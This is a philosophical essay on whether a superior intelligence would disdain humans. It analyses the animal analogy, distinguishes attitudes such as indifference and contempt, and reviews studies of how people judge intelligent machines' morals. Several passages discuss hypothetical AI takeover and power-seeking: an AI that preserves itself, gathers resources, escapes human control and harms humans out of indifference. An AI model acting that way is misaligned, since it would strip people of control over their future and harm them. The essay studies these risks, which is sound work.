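# Would a superior intelligence regard humans as worthless?

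## What the expectation claims, and the attitudes it runs together

Many people expect that a mind much cleverer than ours, whether a machine or an alien, would see humans as humans see animals, and would therefore despise or ignore us. The idea appears in eighteenth-century poetry and astronomy, Victorian satire and early science fiction, and in the past decade or so physicists, computer scientists and campaigners have used it to warn about artificial intelligence. In this debate, a superior intelligence is a mind that far exceeds humans at reasoning, planning and reaching its goals. A mind could meet this definition whatever its goals are, and whether or not it feels anything.

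The expectation that a superior intelligence would regard humans as worthless has a long history but has received little systematic study. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, reviewed the ethics of animals, extraterrestrial life and AI, and found very few authors, if any, who had asked how a superintelligence would judge human beings. Most of what exists is a set of images, such as an ape on display or a flooded anthill. These images imply different attitudes towards humans, and treating them as the same attitude causes a good deal of confusion.

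### Early forms

In *Epistle II* of Alexander Pope's *An Essay on Man* (1733–34), superior beings who saw Isaac Newton unfold the laws of nature "show'd a NEWTON as we show an ape". In the preceding line they admire such wisdom in an earthly shape, so their attitude is closer to that of a crowd at a clever animal's performance than to scorn. Pope was criticizing human pride by pointing out that Newton, whose rules could bind a comet, could not describe one movement of his own mind.

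About twenty years later, the young Immanuel Kant quoted Pope's lines in *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755). Kant supposed that most planets are inhabited and that minds improve with distance from the sun, because colder worlds need bodies made of lighter, more mobile matter. He placed humans in the middle, between duller creatures on Venus and Mercury and beings on Jupiter and Saturn who would marvel at Newton as we marvel at an ape. Kant thought humans would envy the higher beings and take comfort in comparing themselves with the lower ones. He expected no harm from the higher beings, because he believed their clearer insight would also improve their morals.

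In his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", published in the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863 (full text in *Canterbury Pieces*), Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving, with humans doing the selecting, and that man would in time become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected machines to treat humans kindly, as he claimed people on the whole treat their domestic animals, because machines need humans to build, feed and repair them. He also granted that machines might one day reproduce without help, which would remove this reason for kindness. Yet he ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine. A passage in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) criticises people who accept this fate because horses and dogs live comfortably, and calls such a future "dishonourable" however well the animals live.

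With H. G. Wells the comparison turned violent. *The Eve of the War*, the opening chapter of *The War of the Worlds* (1898), introduces Martians whose minds are to human minds as ours are to those of "the beasts that perish". It also gives them a motive. Mars is freezing, its oceans have shrunk to a third of its surface, and Earth is the warm planet within reach. The Martians do rate humans as inferior animals, but they invade because they need somewhere to live. Before anyone judges them, the narrator adds, humans should remember the bison, the dodo and the Tasmanians. (He takes the Aboriginal Tasmanians to have died out entirely, which is false; their descendants live in Tasmania today.)

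All four writers use the same analogy: a superior mind is to humans as humans are to animals. Pope imagines superior beings regarding us with amused admiration, Kant draws a lesson in humility, Butler imagines comfortable servitude, and Wells imagines a war. We can evidently infer very little from the analogy alone about how a superior mind would treat humans.

### Modern versions

The best-known recent image comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions about AI on Reddit in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), published by the Future of Life Institute, reproduces his answers, including the sentence "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Hawking explained that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project could flood an anthill without hating ants. He also suggested that machines might eventually surpass human intelligence by more than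 human intelligence surpasses that of snails. He added that an extremely intelligent AI, whatever its goal, would probably try to survive and gather resources, and that humans might lose their own resources as a result. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) includes the anthill example, in almost the same words, from his last writings.

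Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, generalized the image, writing that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior party may be. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell chose an animal much closer to us, the gorilla. The ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces Russell's description of the gorillas' position today: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The worry is about who decides what happens to gorillas. It doesn't depend on what humans think of them, and many people are very fond of them. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation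 at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell described his research in the same terms, as the problem of how humans can keep power forever over entities that will become more powerful than they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), discussed the same argument with chimpanzees instead of gorillas and judged it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He pointed out that chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

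In 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drew new attention to the comparison. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, published by the campaign group Rise for Animals on 1 October, quotes his scenario of an AI that treats humans "like we treat any other animal". It accumulates power, uses up what humans need and leaves the world uninhabitable for them, with the excuse that it is nothing personal. One of the news anchors interviewing him said that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison for the others, though she does not hate ants.

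### The argument in steps

Some of these writers are talking about power and some about regard. Those who predict how a superior intelligence would regard humans rely, mostly without spelling it out, on an argument that goes by the name of the animal analogy:

1. Humans give animals little weight.
2. They do so because animals are less intelligent.
3. A superior intelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to animals.
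4. So a superior intelligence would give humans little weight.

Step 1 is a claim about how humans treat animals, which varies widely. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes the relation between humans and animals as a model for the risks of superintelligence, but the examples it mentions are domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption, which are hardly a single relation. A household that keeps a spaniel and eats broiler chickens gives the interests of the two animals very different weight.

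Step 2 is a causal claim, but people who assert it often support it by citing the reasons people give for their behaviour. Sam Tucker of Open Paws, quoted by Rise for Animals, says that humans defend their treatment of animals by saying that humans are more intelligent. According to a Vox article excerpted in beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?*, people rationalise cruelty on the basis of a "purportedly superior intellect". But a farmer may cite the stupidity of chickens and keep them in cages because eggs sell. If so, intelligence is only an excuse for what the farmer does for money, and step 2 is false even though many people sincerely repeat it.

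There is also a gap between step 3 and step 4. Even if humans discount animals because of their low intelligence, and the superior mind is as far above us as we are above sheep, it would discount us for the same reason only if intelligence matters to it in the way it matters to us. The analogy assumes that every clever mind would rank other species for the reason humans do. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

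The gorilla problem does not depend on step 2. It rests only on the claims that intelligence brings power and that a more powerful party with different aims will sometimes act against the weaker one's interests. Rejecting the animal analogy therefore does not answer Russell's worry, though that worry alone gives no reason to expect disdain.

### Six attitudes

"Looking on us as animals" can mean at least six things, and each has a familiar example in human life.

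| Attitude | How the agent treats the other's interests | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Gives them no weight at all | An anthill under a building site |
| Discounting | Gives them some weight, but less than similar interests of others | A laboratory mouse that gets an anaesthetic before a fatal experiment |
| Mere use | Serves them as far as the use requires and no further | A battery hen |
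| Hostility | Counts the other's loss as a gain | A hunted wolf |
| Benevolent keeping | Looks after the other's welfare and makes its decisions for it | A pet |
| Contempt | Looks down on the other for falling short of a standard; may leave the weight untouched | A despised rival |

Some of these attitudes differ in the weight *w* that an agent gives to a human interest, on a scale where a similar interest of the agent's own kind has weight 1. Equal concern is *w* = 1, discounting is a value between 0 and 1, indifference is *w* = 0, and hostility is a value below 0. The animal analogy has the word "little" in both its premise and its conclusion, so on a strict reading it predicts discounting. The anthill illustrates indifference. Writers who move from discounting to indifference make the prediction much darker than the argument allows, since a small positive weight multiplied by eight billion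 people can still be a large consideration.

Van Belle expects discounting. He proposes eight principles for the ethics of a sentient superintelligence, including a "gradualist" one that gives species with lower sentience fewer privileges, rights and resources. He has high confidence in it but admits that none of the eight has empirical support. He also calls it speciesism, but that term means giving a being more or less weight merely because of its species. A ranking by sentience or intelligence would put a gifted member of a lower species above a dull member of a higher one.

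The battery hen shows that attention is not a sign of regard. An egg farmer feeds the hen, keeps her warm and protects her from disease, but only while she lays. Butler described the machines' rule over humans as beneficent, but the reasons he gave make it mere use under good conditions, which would last only as long as the machines needed humans to build and repair them. Rise for Animals considers mere use the worst of the possible outcomes, perhaps worse than extinction, with machines breeding, holding and slaughtering humans as humans now do livestock.

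Hostility also requires paying attention to its target, and it is compatible with respect. A rancher who tracks a wolf for a week takes it more seriously than anyone takes an ant. He wants it dead because it can harm him, and he may admire it for the same reason. The Martians in *The War of the Worlds* (1898) are a less clear case. They attack humans, but they want the planet and would presumably have been content to find it empty, so their attitude is closer to the builder's indifference than to the rancher's hostility.

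Benevolent keeping is the mildest of the six attitudes in its effects on welfare, but people still object to it. A dog's owner wants it to be healthy and happy, but also decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it has puppies. *Erewhon* raises the objection that comfort under another's rule may not be a fit life for a human being. Eden adds that a keeper may mean well but misunderstand what people value. A well-meaning superintelligence that did not grasp how much people value freedom and self-expression might decide that a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs was best for everyone.

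### Can anyone feel contempt for an ant?

Contempt differs from the other attitudes in the table because it is a judgement, while the others are mainly ways of weighing or handling someone's interests. A surgeon can despise a patient and still operate with full care, and someone can build on an anthill without having any opinion of the ants.

Michelle Mason's "Contempt as a Moral Attitude" (2003) places contempt alongside resentment, among the attitudes that make sense only towards someone we may demand something of. In Macalester Bell's *Hard Feelings* (2013), a person who feels contempt sees that someone has failed to meet a standard she cares about, thinks less of him as a whole, compares him unfavourably with herself and withdraws. Both discuss contempt between humans, and on either account the standard has to apply to the target. A chess player can despise an opponent who cheats, or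 a fellow professional who has stopped preparing for games, but she cannot in the same way despise an animal for being unable to play.

It seems to follow that nobody feels contempt for an ant, because ants don't fall short of any standard people hold them to. People who say they despise cockroaches are probably describing disgust, which doesn't require a standard.

Ordinary language is looser than this, and so is some older philosophy. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), used "contempt" for the state of neither desiring a thing nor hating it. In that sense, a person holds ants in contempt simply by not caring about them, and the word just means indifference. Kant used both the loose and the strict sense within a few pages. He calls an insect "the most despicable" because it ranks lowest among creatures. But when he says that man would be the creature "most worthy of contempt", were it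 not for the hope of a future life, he is faulting humans for using up excellent capacities on feeding, growing and breeding, which simpler creatures manage with less trouble. That criticism doesn't apply to a louse, because it has no such capacities to waste.

So a superior intelligence could despise humans, in the full sense, if it held them to a standard they could in principle meet. Van Belle imagines alien ships due in 2040 whose crews have picked up every broadcast of human warfare and petty quarrelling. He thinks a superintelligence might likewise judge humanity on its conduct, and he offers a sample scorecard. If such a judge came to despise humans, it would be for cruelty or hypocrisy rather than low intelligence, and it would be treating them as moral agents, which no one does with ants.

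Even if every step of the animal analogy holds, it does not show that a superior intelligence would feel contempt for humans. The wider the gap between the two, the fewer standards they could share, which leaves less basis for contempt and more for indifference. Mason and Bell describe when contempt is fitting, but people often feel it when it is not, as when they scorn others for slowness those others cannot help. A superior mind could make the same mistake, so these accounts show that contempt would be misplaced but do not rule it out.

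### Worthless to whom, and for what

"Worthless" is similarly unclear, because a thing has worth to somebody or for some purpose, and the word alone specifies neither. Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which is worth as a means to something else, from final value, which is worth for its own sake. They distinguish both from moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake, so that ignoring them wrongs it.

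An old sheepdog shows that these attitudes can occur separately. Once the dog can no longer run, it has no instrumental value to the farmer. His daughter may still love it, and it has final value to her. If the farmer beats the dog, he wrongs it, and he would wrong it even if he had no daughter. A painting, by contrast, may have great final value for a collector without having any interests to respect.

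The sentence "a superior intelligence would find humans worthless" therefore covers three separate claims. One is that humans would be of no use to it. The idea of superior intelligence supports this claim better than the other two, because a mind that does everything better needs little help. Even so, the claim is not certain. Butler's machines need mechanics, and Van Belle's list includes an "insurance" principle, by which higher beings would protect other species in case some of those species' qualities, perhaps experiences that depend on a biological body, could not be recreated.

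Another claim is that such a mind would not care about humans for their own sake. Humans being useless to it would not be evidence for this, as the sheepdog example shows. The last claim is that humans would have no moral status, or less than the superior mind has. On most views of morality, a mind's believing this would not make it true. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) raises the possibility that moral status depends on thresholds and that humans have already crossed the last one. Everyone past it would be a moral equal, however superhuman some of them were. If so, a superior intelligence that ranked humans below itself in moral status would be mistaken.

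Kant tells a story about lice that live on a beggar's head and believe that it is the universe and that they are its masterpiece. He remarks that we find lice worthless, but that nature sustains their kind as readily as it sustains better creatures, and is equally indifferent to losing either. The lice mistake their value to themselves for their value to everything. A person who concludes that humanity has no value because a superior mind has no use for it makes the reverse error, mistaking a lack of value to one mind for a lack of any value.

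### The same flood, from different causes

If Hawking's dam were going to flood a valley with a town of ten thousand people, these distinctions might seem academic to the residents.

The system planning the dam could flood the valley and drown the same people for two different reasons. Suppose it aims to produce a certain amount of electricity, and its objective doesn't mention the residents. It knows the town is there and floods the valley because it is the cheapest site. Now suppose instead that the system has studied the residents, has found them lazy and cruel by a standard it believes they should meet, and floods the valley because it thinks they deserve no better.

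Different things would have saved the townspeople in each case. The indifferent planner has nothing against the town and would build in the next valley if that were even slightly cheaper. A legal ban it could not evade would stop it, as would a heavy charge for every house lost or a term for human lives in its objective. Testimony to the residents' good character would not, because no part of the plan depends on it. The contemptuous planner's objective may already include a term for human lives, but the planner has given these particular lives less value. It might respond to evidence that its judgment was mistaken, to a change in how the townspeople behave, or to an argument that people who fail a standard do not forfeit their lives.

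Discounting gives a different result. A planner that set *w* at one thousandth would treat the drowning of the town as it would treat the deaths of ten of its own kind. Unlike a planner that set *w* at zero, it would presumably spend something to avoid that, and in many valleys this would be enough to save the town.

Each writer's remedy makes sense only against the attitude that writer has in mind. Hawking, who feared indifference, asked for goals that match ours. According to Rise for Animals, Soares thinks the root of the problem is that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans at all, which is a less hopeful version of the same diagnosis. Van Belle wants design changes too, but he also wants humanity to behave better so that a future AI will judge it well. Rise for Animals wants people to start by caring for animals, because it believes AI learns its attitudes from ours. Behaving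 better could help if an AI judges us or learns from our example, but it wouldn't stop an AI that pursues its plans with no interest in what humans are like, unless the way people built it gave it that interest.

### Three questions under one sentence

Someone who says that a superior intelligence would see us as we see ants may be answering any of three questions. The first is why people expect this, which is a question for psychology. The second is whether such a mind would disregard humans, which calls for a prediction about minds that do not yet exist or that nobody has met. The third is whether it would be right to disregard them, which is a question for moral philosophy.

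The answers are more independent of one another than they may seem. People might expect contempt for poor reasons, such as having once been humiliated by clever people, and the expectation might still come true. A superior intelligence might flood the valley and be wrong to do so. Or it might have excellent reasons to rank human interests below its own and still look after humans, much as some people think a dog matters less than a child but still pay for the dog's operation.

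Wells's narrator shows how quickly the questions merge. After recalling the dodo and the Tasmanians, he asks whether humans are "such apostles of mercy as to complain". That question is about hypocrisy. Humans may have lost the right to complain because of what they have done, but that would not make the invasion just. The human record also doesn't predict an invasion unless Martians have something like human motives, which Wells gives them by putting them on a dying planet. Tucker makes a similar jump in the remark about intelligence, from how people justify using animals to how an AI "is going to treat us". That jump relies on a theory about what machines learn, which evidence could support or refute.

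## Why people expect contempt from a smarter mind

Nobody has met a superior intelligence, so people who expect one to despise humans cannot have learned this from experience. Psychologists, philosophers and writers on AI have suggested several sources for this belief. A few explain why people would expect contempt. Others explain only why people would be afraid, and people can fear something, such as a flood, without expecting it to despise them. The evidence ranges from experiments on thousands of people to plausible stories with no data.

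### Predicting a strange mind from one's own

People predict what someone else will do by imagining what they would feel and want in that person's position, because they cannot calculate what happens in that person's brain. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies the book Soares co-wrote, points out that this method works well only when the two minds are alike. It gives the example of old pulp magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. The illustrators probably had no theory of why an insect-like creature would desire a human woman. They found the women attractive themselves and did not find it odd that the aliens would too.

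People who wonder how a superintelligence would see humans may make the mistake of projection, which means predicting another mind's attitudes from one's own. They imagine being far cleverer than everyone around them, notice a little impatience or disdain in themselves, and assume the machine would feel the same.

Anthropomorphism is the habit of giving human traits, motives or emotions to things that aren't human. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* mentions pets, gods and personal computers as familiar targets. The best-known theory of when people do this comes from the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, and it has three factors. The first is knowledge. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, explains that people reason about an unfamiliar agent from what they know best, which is themselves and then humans in general. The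 second is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more likely to find a companion in a machine. The third is people's need to understand and predict the things they deal with. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, people anthropomorphise more when an agent's behaviour makes them anxious and when predicting it matters to them.

Experimental evidence supports that last factor. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues gave people descriptions of gadgets, some predictable and some not. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that people anthropomorphised the unpredictable gadgets significantly more. A superintelligence would be far harder to predict than a gadget, and far more would depend on predicting it correctly. If the theory is correct, people would therefore tend to attribute human traits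 to it.

But projection alone doesn't explain why people would expect contempt rather than some other human trait. A patient teacher who imagined being the cleverest mind on Earth might project her patience. People might expect contempt because they feel it when they imagine being far more intelligent than others, or because they know how humans treat the less clever and expect the same from anyone in that position. The second explanation is closely related to the animal analogy, in which people project the conduct of the whole human species. One could test for projection by asking people how they feel about those less intelligent than themselves, and then how they think a superintelligence would feel about humans. If they are projecting, the more scornful people should expect more scorn. The gadget experiment is weaker support because it shows only that people project human traits in general.

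Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, thinks people also enlarge what they project. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, he describes a habit of crediting AI with "super" versions of traits that people perceive in themselves. People can think two moves ahead, so they assume a superintelligence must be the same sort of thinker but able to think thirty moves ahead. Rao replies that a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead. He concludes that the special fears people have of AI are nonsense, but the example doesn't justify that conclusion, since a timetable cannot plan around an obstacle. His description of the habit is still useful, because if cleverness makes some people a little proud, it is easy to suppose that enormous cleverness would bring enormous pride.

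The companion page to Soares's book finds a related confusion in *The Matrix*. It reads the film as assuming that machines would be disgusted by human illogic and emotion. The mistake is to assume that a machine is cold inside because it is cold outside, and then to give it an emotional reaction to human emotions. The page is just as critical of the claim that AIs will want revenge for years of unpaid work. Yet it still holds that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, out of indifference, so people can reject these projections and still be frightened of AI.

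### Intelligence as a rank

The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a more specific explanation that does account for the disdain. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." In some primates, including humans, individuals compete for rank, and those at the top push the others around. Pinker thinks people have come to treat intelligence as this kind of rank, so they expect whoever has the most of it to behave like a dominant male.

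Pinker set out the animal analogy in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). His version adds that technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones. He traces this thinking to the Great Chain of Being, the old picture of creation as a single ladder from lifeless matter up through animals and humans to God. Pope and Kant both placed their superior beings on a version of this ladder.

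Pinker objects that the argument confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and that ability does not supply the goal. Humans have both reasoning power and a drive to beat rivals because natural selection, which is competitive, produced the two together. An engineer could build one without the other. He gives the example of the shmoos, creatures in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He compares the fear that a clever machine will enslave us to a fear that jets, having overtaken eagles, will start carrying off cattle.

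The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The companion page to Soares's book notes that it did so without enjoying chess or wishing to prove itself the best. An ambitious young human player would play badly without those motives, but Deep Blue didn't need them, and it certainly had no low opinion of Kasparov.

This is a good objection to the idea that contempt comes with intelligence automatically, but it is less reassuring, because an agent that doesn't care about rank may still want things that people need. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, complained that Pinker overlooks instrumental convergence. This is the usual name for the point Hawking made on Reddit, that an AI with almost any goal would try to survive and gather resources, even without a drive for dominance. In response to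 the scenario where an AI managing a dam drowns a town, Pinker said he thought a system smart enough to be dangerous would be too smart to misunderstand its instructions so badly. The reply on the companion page is that a superintelligence would know exactly what people wanted, and the worry is whether it would care.

Pinker also predicted slow progress and wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build a general AI. Both remarks are now out of date, but his point about motives does not depend on them. He has shown that a superior intelligence could lack a drive for status, though how likely that is depends on how the mind came about. Aliens would presumably be products of natural selection, as humans are, so they might have evolved such a drive along with their intelligence for the same reason we did. An AI that learned from human writing might also pick up some human attitudes to rank.

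In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the historian of AI Stephen Cave argues that people have long used the concept of intelligence to justify hierarchies, and discusses its part in patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate for themselves. Cave connects this history to AI in *Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, writing "No wonder we fear super-smart robots". People who have accepted for centuries that the clever may rule the less clever have good reason to be nervous about machines cleverer than they are.

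Cave's explanation fits contempt better than most of the others, because people who justified their rule by their intelligence did look down on those they ruled. He suggests only that this way of thinking might be influencing the debate about AI. Historical evidence can show that the people who now fear AI had access to the idea that intelligence entitles its owners to rule. Showing that their fear came from that idea would take other evidence, such as a finding that the fear is stronger among people who believe it.

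### Expecting others to think the worst of us

People's beliefs about how other groups see their own, which psychologists call metaperceptions, also tend to be too negative. In "Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts" (2020), Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara found that people, including both American Democrats and Republicans, consistently overestimated how much a rival group would dislike their own group's actions. People made this error when the groups were competing but not when they were cooperating. Telling them that they had guessed wrong made them less inclined to assume that the other side was being obstructive on purpose.

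Nour Kteily, Gordon Hodson and Emile Bruneau (2016) studied a harsher belief, that another group sees one's own as less than human. They looked more at the effects of this belief than at how often it is mistaken. People who felt dehumanised were more likely to dehumanise the other group in return and to support aggression against it.

If people carried this habit over to machines, they would expect a superintelligence to think worse of humans than it actually did, especially if they saw it as a competitor. That would explain why they expect contempt in particular, because the error is about how others regard us. But the studies were about human groups, and Lees and Cikara could check people's guesses by asking the other side what it thought. Nobody can yet do that with a superintelligence. Extending the finding to AI is a reasonable guess that still needs its own experiment.

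Wariness of strangers may also contribute. In Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist argues that violence was common among early humans, so evolution favoured those who were alarmed by signs of unfamiliar minds nearby, and more alarmed the more capable those minds seemed. The article compares this fear to ghost stories, almost all of which have an ordinary person become a remorseless, determined killer after death, even though a ghost needs nothing and can't be hurt. It also notes that pandas and three-toed sloths are far cleverer than wasps and much less aggressive. The article presents no data of its own, and its theory explains why people expect danger from a smarter mind, which is different from expecting contempt. Armed strangers might attack a camp out of hunger or fear without looking down on the people in it.

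In research on stereotypes, Susan Fiske and others have found that people judge one another on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe these as answers to the questions of whether someone wishes me harm and whether they could carry it out. A person can seem kind but useless, or highly capable and selfish. In Fiske's work, the rich are a standard example of a group that people see as competent but cold. A superintelligence is competent by definition, and people often think of machines as cold, so the same stereotype seems to fit it. People who apply the stereotype would expect a mind that doesn't care about us, and that indifference can easily feel like contempt, as it can with a brilliant but distant colleague.

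### Stories, and a bad conscience

People most readily trace this expectation to fiction. An essay in Noema notes that since Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, stories about AI have repeatedly returned to the question of whether humanity's creations will rise up and consume their creator. Most people have encountered many more fictional superintelligences than papers about real AI, and vivid examples are easier to recall.

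Novelists, however, have their own reasons for making a superior mind hostile or scornful. A story needs conflict, and readers can follow a villain who sneers at people more easily than an indifferent process that reorganises the atmosphere. Fiction is therefore poor evidence of what superior minds would be like. It may also explain less than it seems to about why people expect contempt, because writers and readers share the same habits of projection. The pulp artists painted lustful aliens because the idea seemed natural to them, and the pictures sold because it seemed natural to the buyers too. The covers may have spread the idea without being its source.

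Other people expect contempt because they think humanity has earned it. In *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith compares humans to a virus, saying that they multiply until they have used up every resource in a place and then move on. Van Belle's imagined alien crews would also judge humans on their conduct.

A person who thinks this way may be projecting too, since she assumes that the superior mind would share her standards and be as upset by factory farms as she is. But she is also arguing that the human record is bad, that a superior intelligence would hold humans to a moral standard, and that it would blame the species rather than the individuals responsible. Her guilty conscience doesn't settle whether any of these claims is true. She also assumes that the superior mind has good morals, because a mind that didn't care about cruelty would have no reason to despise us for it.

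### What people infer when a machine gets smarter

Simon Myers and Jim Everett ran nine experiments on what ordinary people assume about the morals of intelligent machines. About 3,900 people took part, all in the United Kingdom. Myers and Everett describe the experiments as preregistered, meaning that they filed their plans before collecting the data. In every experiment, raising a machine's intelligence improved people's opinion of its morals, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a smarter mind naturally struck people as colder or more scornful.

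In Pilot A, 331 people read one of two accounts of what experts think about AI: either that it would probably become far more intelligent than the cleverest human, or that in the near future it could not become smart in the way humans are. Everyone then rated future AI on scales from 1 to 7. Those who read that AI would probably surpass humans expected it to be more moral (a mean of 3.20 against 2.57) and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05).

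On another scale, where −3 meant much less moral than a human and 0 meant equally moral, even the more intelligent AI scored −1.16. So people thought intelligence would improve a machine's morals, but not enough to match a human's.

The other studies were about particular agents. In Pilot B, an AI either suggested a promising vaccine or failed to. In Pilots C and D, an AI roughly as capable as existing chatbots became superintelligent, or nearly so, after a breakthrough. Participants in Study 1a (695 people) were told that experts had found either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom to be extremely high or very low in intelligence or in morality. In Study 1b (739 people), the agent began low and then improved dramatically, the AI through an advance in machine learning and Tom by taking a pill.

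In Studies 2a (353 people) and 2b (362 people), Myers and Everett repeated these two designs but defined intelligence more narrowly for participants, as only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. They also split morality into moral competence (knowing what people consider wrong, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining a moral judgement) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair).

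The table shows how participants rated the AI, with the less intelligent version first. For Studies 2a and 2b, the morality column shows moral motivation. The comparison with a human uses a scale from −3 to 3 and refers to the more intelligent version.

| Study | Morality (1–7) | Compared with average human | Trust (1–7) | Danger (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 2.57 → 3.20 | −1.16 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
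| Pilot B | 2.72 → 3.65 | −0.76 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | 3.22 → 3.46 | −0.77 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | 2.68 → 3.12 | −1.11 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Study 1a | 2.55 → 3.49 | −0.76 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b | 2.43 → 3.54 | −0.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | 2.77 → 4.03 | −0.03 | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| Study 2b | 2.76 → 4.51 | 0.35 | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

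The results for moral motivation are the most surprising. Participants expected a machine that had become better at reaching its goals, whatever those were, to care more about helping people and not harming them. They expected its moral competence to rise further, which is less surprising because a cleverer machine would plausibly know more about morality. In Study 3 (365 people), Myers and Everett asked directly how a jump from very low intelligence to superintelligence would change the agent. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants expected the AI's moral competence to rise by about 19 points and its moral motivation by about 14.

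Danger ratings varied across the studies. A smarter AI seemed clearly more dangerous in Pilots A, C and D, and in Study 3, where people expected danger to rise by about 13 points. Greater intelligence made no difference to the ratings in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a. Ratings fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b, but the statistical evidence for those falls is weak. Pilot B's smarter AI had just helped to find a vaccine, which may have made it seem benign. Participants in Studies 1b and 2b already rated the dim AI as fairly dangerous, perhaps because a stupid machine can cause harm by mistake. But Study 3 also started with a dim AI, so the starting point can't fully explain the differences between studies.

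Myers and Everett suggest that greater ability makes a machine more capable of harm, but the better motives people attribute to it make it seem less likely to do any. Study 3 gives this some support. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected more trustworthiness and less danger. Once motivation was held constant, those who expected a larger rise in moral competence trusted the agent less. People evidently distrust a mind that understands morality better without caring about it more, but they don't assume that a smarter machine would be like that.

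Pilot C comes closest to the situation people fear from superintelligence, because it starts with today's AI and ends with something far beyond it. The optimistic inference was also weakest there. Expected morality rose by only 0.24 points, trust fell slightly, and danger rose by 0.83. Much of the larger gain in the later studies may come from making a very unintelligent machine ordinarily sensible, which isn't the change people worry about.

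The ratings of Tom, the human, show that people don't treat all intelligence alike. In Study 1b, people rated him slightly more moral when the pill made him brilliant (4.22, up from 3.99), but also more dangerous (3.98, up from 3.34). In Study 2b, they credited him with better motives after the pill but trusted him no more than before. Koverola and colleagues (2022) found a much colder reaction. Myers and Everett report that people in that study associated superhuman intelligence from brain technology with immorality and tended to dehumanise those who had it.

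Myers and Everett think that enhancing a human may offend people's sense of what is pure or natural, and that this doesn't apply to an AI. They may be right, although a pill isn't very natural either. Tom started out with very low intelligence, so participants may have seen his pill partly as a treatment. Whatever the explanation, the disdain in Koverola's study was felt by ordinary people towards the superior mind.

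None of this directly measures whether people expect contempt. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary agents and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous each would be, but weren't asked what it would think of humans. The results count against the idea that people automatically assume a smarter mind is colder. They count less against someone who thinks humanity deserves contempt, because she agrees that a smarter mind would be more moral and may expect it to judge us harshly for that reason.

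### What an explanation of a belief can show

Suppose a man's last manager despised him, and this makes him sure that his new manager does too. She may, and rejecting his belief just because it came from a bad source would be a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But if his experience with the last manager is his only reason, it isn't a good one, and he should stop being sure. If he has also seen an email in which the new manager calls him an idiot, that email is evidence regardless of his history with the last one.

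Someone who expects contempt from a superior intelligence only because she can imagine feeling it in the machine's place should give up her confidence, unless she has grounds for thinking the machine resembles her. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a rank should do the same once she notices that Deep Blue was intelligent, at least at chess, but had no interest in rank. This still doesn't mean that a superior mind would value humans.

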